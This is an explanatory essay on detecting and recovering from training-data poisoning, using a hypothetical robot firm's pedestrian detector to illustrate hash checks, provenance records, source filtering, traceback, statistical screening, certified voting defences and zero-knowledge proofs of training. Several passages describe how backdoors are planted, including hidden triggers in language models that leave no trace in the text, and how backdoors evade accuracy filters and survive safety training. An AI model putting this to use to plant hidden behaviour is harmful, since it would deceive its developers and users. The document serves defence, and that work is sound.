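A failed check shows that a file has changed, but files on the web often change for ordinary reasons. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of captioned web pictures, with a download from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites re-encode, crop and resize pictures, and any of these changes the hash. *Dataset Collections* (2026) notes that a small edit to a medical scan's metadata or compression can also produce a completely different hash.

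If the robot firm's 262,144 public frames came as a list of web addresses and aged at the same rate, about 143,000 of them would be online but changed. An engineer would be unlikely to find 26 poisoned frames among them. She could discard every mismatch, but that would leave only a third of the dataset.

The 2023 study advises against relying on a perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, because an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that has the right hash.

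More recent tests show similar losses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of the addresses tested from DataComp, another list of web pictures, still returned a file in April 2026. *RefinedGAW* (2026) publishes an index of pages and documents from the German academic web, but not their text. In August 2026, its developers could download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs in a sample.

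Text-recognition software was a second source of mismatches in the PDFs. Of the PDFs that downloaded, 56% were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. Only 36% of those identical files yielded the same text as before, because the software doesn't always give the same output for the same input. A firm with a step like this in its pipeline should store and hash the output, since it may be unable to recreate it.

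Keeping copies avoids most of these problems. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose maintainers can archive every image themselves, and do, because the images are in the public domain. Once the robot firm has downloaded and hashed its public frames, it no longer depends on the websites either. A mismatch in its own storage has few innocent explanations, such as a disk fault or a program that re-saved a file, and an engineer can check each one.

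Few people checked hashes on web datasets in 2023. Of the ten datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, only two came with hashes, and for each of those only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the most widely used downloader, but it protects only people who use the option.

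### Custody and truth

Hashes and signatures document who held the data and what they did to it, but they don't show that the data is accurate. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes hashing training data so that an auditor can later confirm which data a developer used. It acknowledges that the hashes don't show whether somebody had manipulated the data, so the auditor still has to check for that separately.

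The most serious objection to provenance records as a defence against poisoning is that they do not detect data doctored before upload. If someone uploads three doctored recordings to a public robotics platform, each receives a valid hash, and every later check will confirm that the recordings have not changed since then.

The record can still narrow down who manipulated the data and which data to remove. Suppose the robot firm finds 12 frames in which wheelchair users have no boxes, and the record shows that the same annotator signed all 12. If 60 annotators had labelled equal shares of the frames and the errors were scattered at random, the chance that one annotator had signed all 12 would be less than one in a billion billion. The firm can start by reviewing that annotator's 17,476 frames. At ten seconds each, this would take about 49 hours, compared with 2,900 hours for the whole training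 set.

That doesn't prove he did it deliberately. The labelling firm may have sent him all the wheelchair frames, or somebody may have stolen his key. The record also doesn't help the firm notice the first bad label. And if the culprit is a stranger who used a throwaway account, the firm can remove his uploads but will probably never identify him.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) tested a tool that records which authors contributed to each item in a training set, and measured how much this record reduces unnecessary deletion. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, a record kept only for the dataset as a whole would have meant deleting 101 times as much data as an author's removal request required. A record for each item reduced this to 1.3 times. Recording slowed data processing by 1.3% to 19%, depending on the software. A firm could use the same kind of record to remove a saboteur's work.

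The tool can also relink items whose hashes no longer match. It looks for an old item with a similar meaning and copies that item's sources to the new one. This is useful after a harmless edit, but an attacker might exploit it by making a doctored item similar enough to a trusted one to be given its sources. A security check should therefore treat these links as guesses.

### Filtering data by its source

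A firm can also use provenance to look for poison before it trains the final model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, described what they believed was the first such method in 2017. They reasoned that an attacker usually controls only some of the sources, such as a few sensors or accounts, so an engineer should judge all the data from one source together:

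1. Group the untrusted data by source.
2. Train one model on all of it and another without one source's data.
3. Test both on a small set of trusted data.
4. If the model does better without that source, discard the source's data.
5. Repeat for the next source.

For the robot, a source could be an annotator, a robot or an outside dataset. The firm would need about one extra training run per source, far fewer than it would need to test every frame separately.

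If the firm has no trusted data, the engineer instead splits all the data into a training half and a testing half, and removes the source under examination from both. Otherwise a dishonest source can influence its own test. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this with 200 genuine data points and 30 false ones. Removing the false points from the training half alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the dishonest source appeared useful. Removing them from both halves raised it to 93%.

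Most of their experiments used artificial data with two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. These are the results when each device supplied 50 data points:

| Devices under the attacker's control | Accuracy with no defence | With source filtering | With all poison removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
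| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Filtering helped greatly when the attacker controlled between 20% and 50% of the devices. At 10%, it did worse than no defence, probably because it discarded honest devices. Filtering also needed enough trusted data. In a run with 1,000 training points, it did not help until the trusted set reached 120 points, and it was nearly perfect at 280.

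The experiments tested the filter under favourable conditions. Only dishonest devices sent poisoned data, they sent nothing else, and nobody could forge the provenance. The attacker also wanted to lower the model's overall accuracy, which is what the filter measures. A backdoor barely affects accuracy until its trigger appears, so a filter of this kind would have no basis for discarding data from whoever planted it.

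### Tracing a fault back to the data

Sometimes a firm learns about poisoned data only when the finished model makes a mistake. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, developed a way to work back from one mistake to the examples that caused it:

1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights.
2. Take one group and remove its influence from the model with an unlearning shortcut.
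3. If the model makes the same mistake at least as confidently as before, clear the group.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new groups and repeat.

A group is innocent if ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y). Here x is the input the model got wrong, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model without the group. The error ℓ is small when a model gives the answer y confidently, so the condition means removing the group did not weaken the attack.

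Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of poisoning attack against image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those rates, it would find 484 of 500 poisoned frames with orange umbrellas and wrongly flag about eight other frames. The provenance record could then show whether the 484 frames came from one upload, one annotator or one compromised server.

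Judging each example separately worked much less well, because poisoned examples work as a group and each has little influence alone. An older technique that estimates the influence of single examples scored below 69% on both measures for a set of small photographs. On a larger collection, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

The method works only if someone notices the mistake and keeps the input that caused it, and if the firm still has the full training set. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that earlier tracing methods also do less well on unbalanced data, and a robot's data is unbalanced because wheelchairs and prams rarely appear in it. The paper extends tracing to federated learning by having the server save each participant's contributions at intervals during training, so that it can later identify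 which participants planted the fault.

An attacker may delete the poisoned examples after training. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has the model but not its training data, and so can only search the model for a trigger. A firm with a manifest of its training files can also see which files disappeared after the training run and look for them in its backups.

Tracing doesn't work on an omission attack because someone has removed the relevant examples before training, so they aren't in the training set to be found. The firm would have to find the gap by comparing the training set with an earlier manifest.

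### Statistical screening

Because a manifest check can't find data that was bad from the start, a firm may also screen the data for suspicious patterns. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced activation clustering, which needs no trusted data. The method takes the examples that share a label and groups them by the activity they cause inside the trained network. Poisoned examples tend to form a separate group, because the network classifies them by the trigger rather than by the features that normally go with the label.

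Stokes and colleagues point out that such methods are statistical, so they raise false alarms and miss some poisoned data. Suppose a screen catches 99% of poisoned frames and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the robot firm's dataset had 250 poisoned frames, the screen would flag about 248 of them and about 10,500 clean frames, so about one flagged frame in 43 would be poisoned. A manifest check doesn't have this problem, since a file in the firm's own storage either matches its hash or doesn't.

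A reviewer who searches training data for an unwanted behaviour may find no trace of it, even if the data has been poisoned to cause it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training text. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the text was enough. They proposed the technique as a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody had used their data, but an attacker could also use it.

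### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same even if somebody had inserted, changed or deleted up to a certain number of training examples. It limits the harm that bad data can do but, unlike a check or a screen, doesn't identify that data.

The most common kind relies on a vote. The firm splits its frames into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes the majority answer. It assigns each frame to a part based on the frame itself rather than its position in a list, so adding or deleting one frame doesn't move the others to different parts and affects only one model.

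In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The leading answer is therefore safe against k such alterations if:

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the top two answers. Suppose the robot firm trains 100 models, and 70 detect a pedestrian in a certain spot while 30 don't. The lead is 40, so no set of 19 alterations could have changed the answer. The guarantee holds even if somebody altered the data before the firm registered it. No other method here covers both poisoning and deletions that early.

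Each of the 100 models learns from only about 10,500 frames, so each will be less accurate, and the robot would have to run all of them. Protecting against 250 alterations requires a lead of 501 votes, so it needs at least 501 models, each trained on about 2,100 frames. Protecting against two deletions is much easier because a lead of five votes is enough. Certified defences are therefore most practical against very small attacks, which sampling is likely to miss.

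In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) trained models on random selections of the data and calculated separate guarantees for insertions, deletions and changes. The guarantee gets stronger if the defender can rule out some kinds of alteration or knows that part of the data is clean. A provenance record could help with both. For example, if a witnessed manifest shows that nobody has deleted anything since registration, the firm can concentrate on what may have gone wrong earlier.

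Other versions of the defence are more efficient when attackers can change only labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes one in which all the models first learn from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labelled examples are split between them. This would suit a firm that has more confidence in its camera images than in its annotators' labels.

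Researchers still test most of these methods on small images. Chen and colleagues and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) both used handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. A pedestrian detector has to draw boxes around people as well as choose between labels, so the voting rule would need some adapting.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that a language model's output wouldn't change at all from a guarantee that it wouldn't become a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, because many different sentences can be equally safe. Ghitu and Wicker certified the commands that a software agent sends to its tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training data. In practical tests, splitting the data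 among several models and having them vote also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running all the models for each answer is still slow, which they describe as an open problem.

| Method | Data poisoned before registration | Deleted data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifest check | Misses it | Finds deletions made after registration | A definite answer for each file |
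| Statistical screening | Finds some | Misses it | A list of suspects, with false alarms |
| Certified defence | Limits its effect | Limits its effect | A guarantee about one prediction |

### Proving which data a model learned from

Even a perfect manifest check can't prove to an outsider that the firm trained its detector on the data it checked. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the results, but that takes as much computation as the original run and requires access to all the data.

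A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems in principle. *ZKBoost* (2026), which develops one for models built from decision trees, defines it in two steps. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset and another to the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) compares a commitment to a sealed envelope, which hides its contents and prevents the sender from swapping them later. The developer then proves that running the agreed training procedure on the committed dataset produces the committed model, without revealing anything else about either.

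According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a system called ZkAudit lets auditors request calculations on the committed data and receive a proof that each answer is correct. For example, an accident investigator could ask how many training frames have a wheelchair label without seeing any of the frames.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. The developer has to prove every adjustment to the weights, and a training run makes thousands or millions of them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier called VGG-11. If each step took as long to prove for the robot firm's detector and processed 64 frames, proving a single pass through the training set would take about 170 days.

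Fine-tuning may be more practical to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for a method that trains only a small set of extra weights, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Anyone could verify the finished proof in under a fifth of a second. The system replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

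Liang and colleagues' own proofs are much faster, taking 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations in the model. The proofs show how well a committed model performs on text that an auditor chooses afterwards, but not which data it was trained on. A model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor's text happened to include the trigger.

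No system yet covers the whole path from raw data to finished model. Balan and colleagues identified data preparation as a gap in 2025, because existing pipelines couldn't fully prove how developers had turned raw files into a training set. The robot firm blurs, crops and selects frames at this stage, which would give a saboteur many opportunities. A proof of training also doesn't show that the data is accurate. If the registered dataset contains false labels, the firm can still prove that it trained its detector on them.

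### Recovering from damage

Finding the damage doesn't repair it. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* counts the undo button and the return to a known good state as part of data integrity, and argues that recovery from breaches needs more research. For the robot firm, a recovery might go like this:

1. Stop any training on the damaged data, and put the last unaffected detector back on the robots.
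2. Restore the changed and missing frames from a backup, and hash each one to confirm that it matches the manifest.
3. Use the provenance record to list every detector and auto-labeller that learned from the damaged data.
4. Retrain those models from scratch, or from a copy saved before the damage.
5. Test them on a test set that has passed its own manifest check.

The manifest is useful in the second step because backups can be damaged too. If three backups contain three versions of a frame, the hash shows which one is the original.

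Retraining matters because repairing the data doesn't change a model already trained on it, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that planted behaviour can also survive safety training.

A firm that knows which examples to remove can use unlearning, which takes less compute than retraining. Xue tested unlearning on a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Forgetting the items that the provenance record linked to an author damaged the model's other abilities less than forgetting the same number of random items. But unlearning can't undo a deletion, because the model needs to learn from the missing frames.

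The firm also has to run its checks often enough for the backups to be useful. Suppose it keeps daily backups for 30 days but checks the manifest every 90 days. If someone deletes frames the day after a check, the firm will discover the loss 89 days later, when every remaining backup lacks them too. It should either check at least once a month or keep some backups longer.

Detecting the loss is useful even if there is no backup. The firm can delay a release, withdraw a detector, or keep its robots away from places where the missing data matters most. If the record includes when and where each lost frame was taken, staff can go back and film similar scenes. This may be possible for scenes of wheelchair users on an ordinary pavement, but not for footage of last winter's snowstorm.
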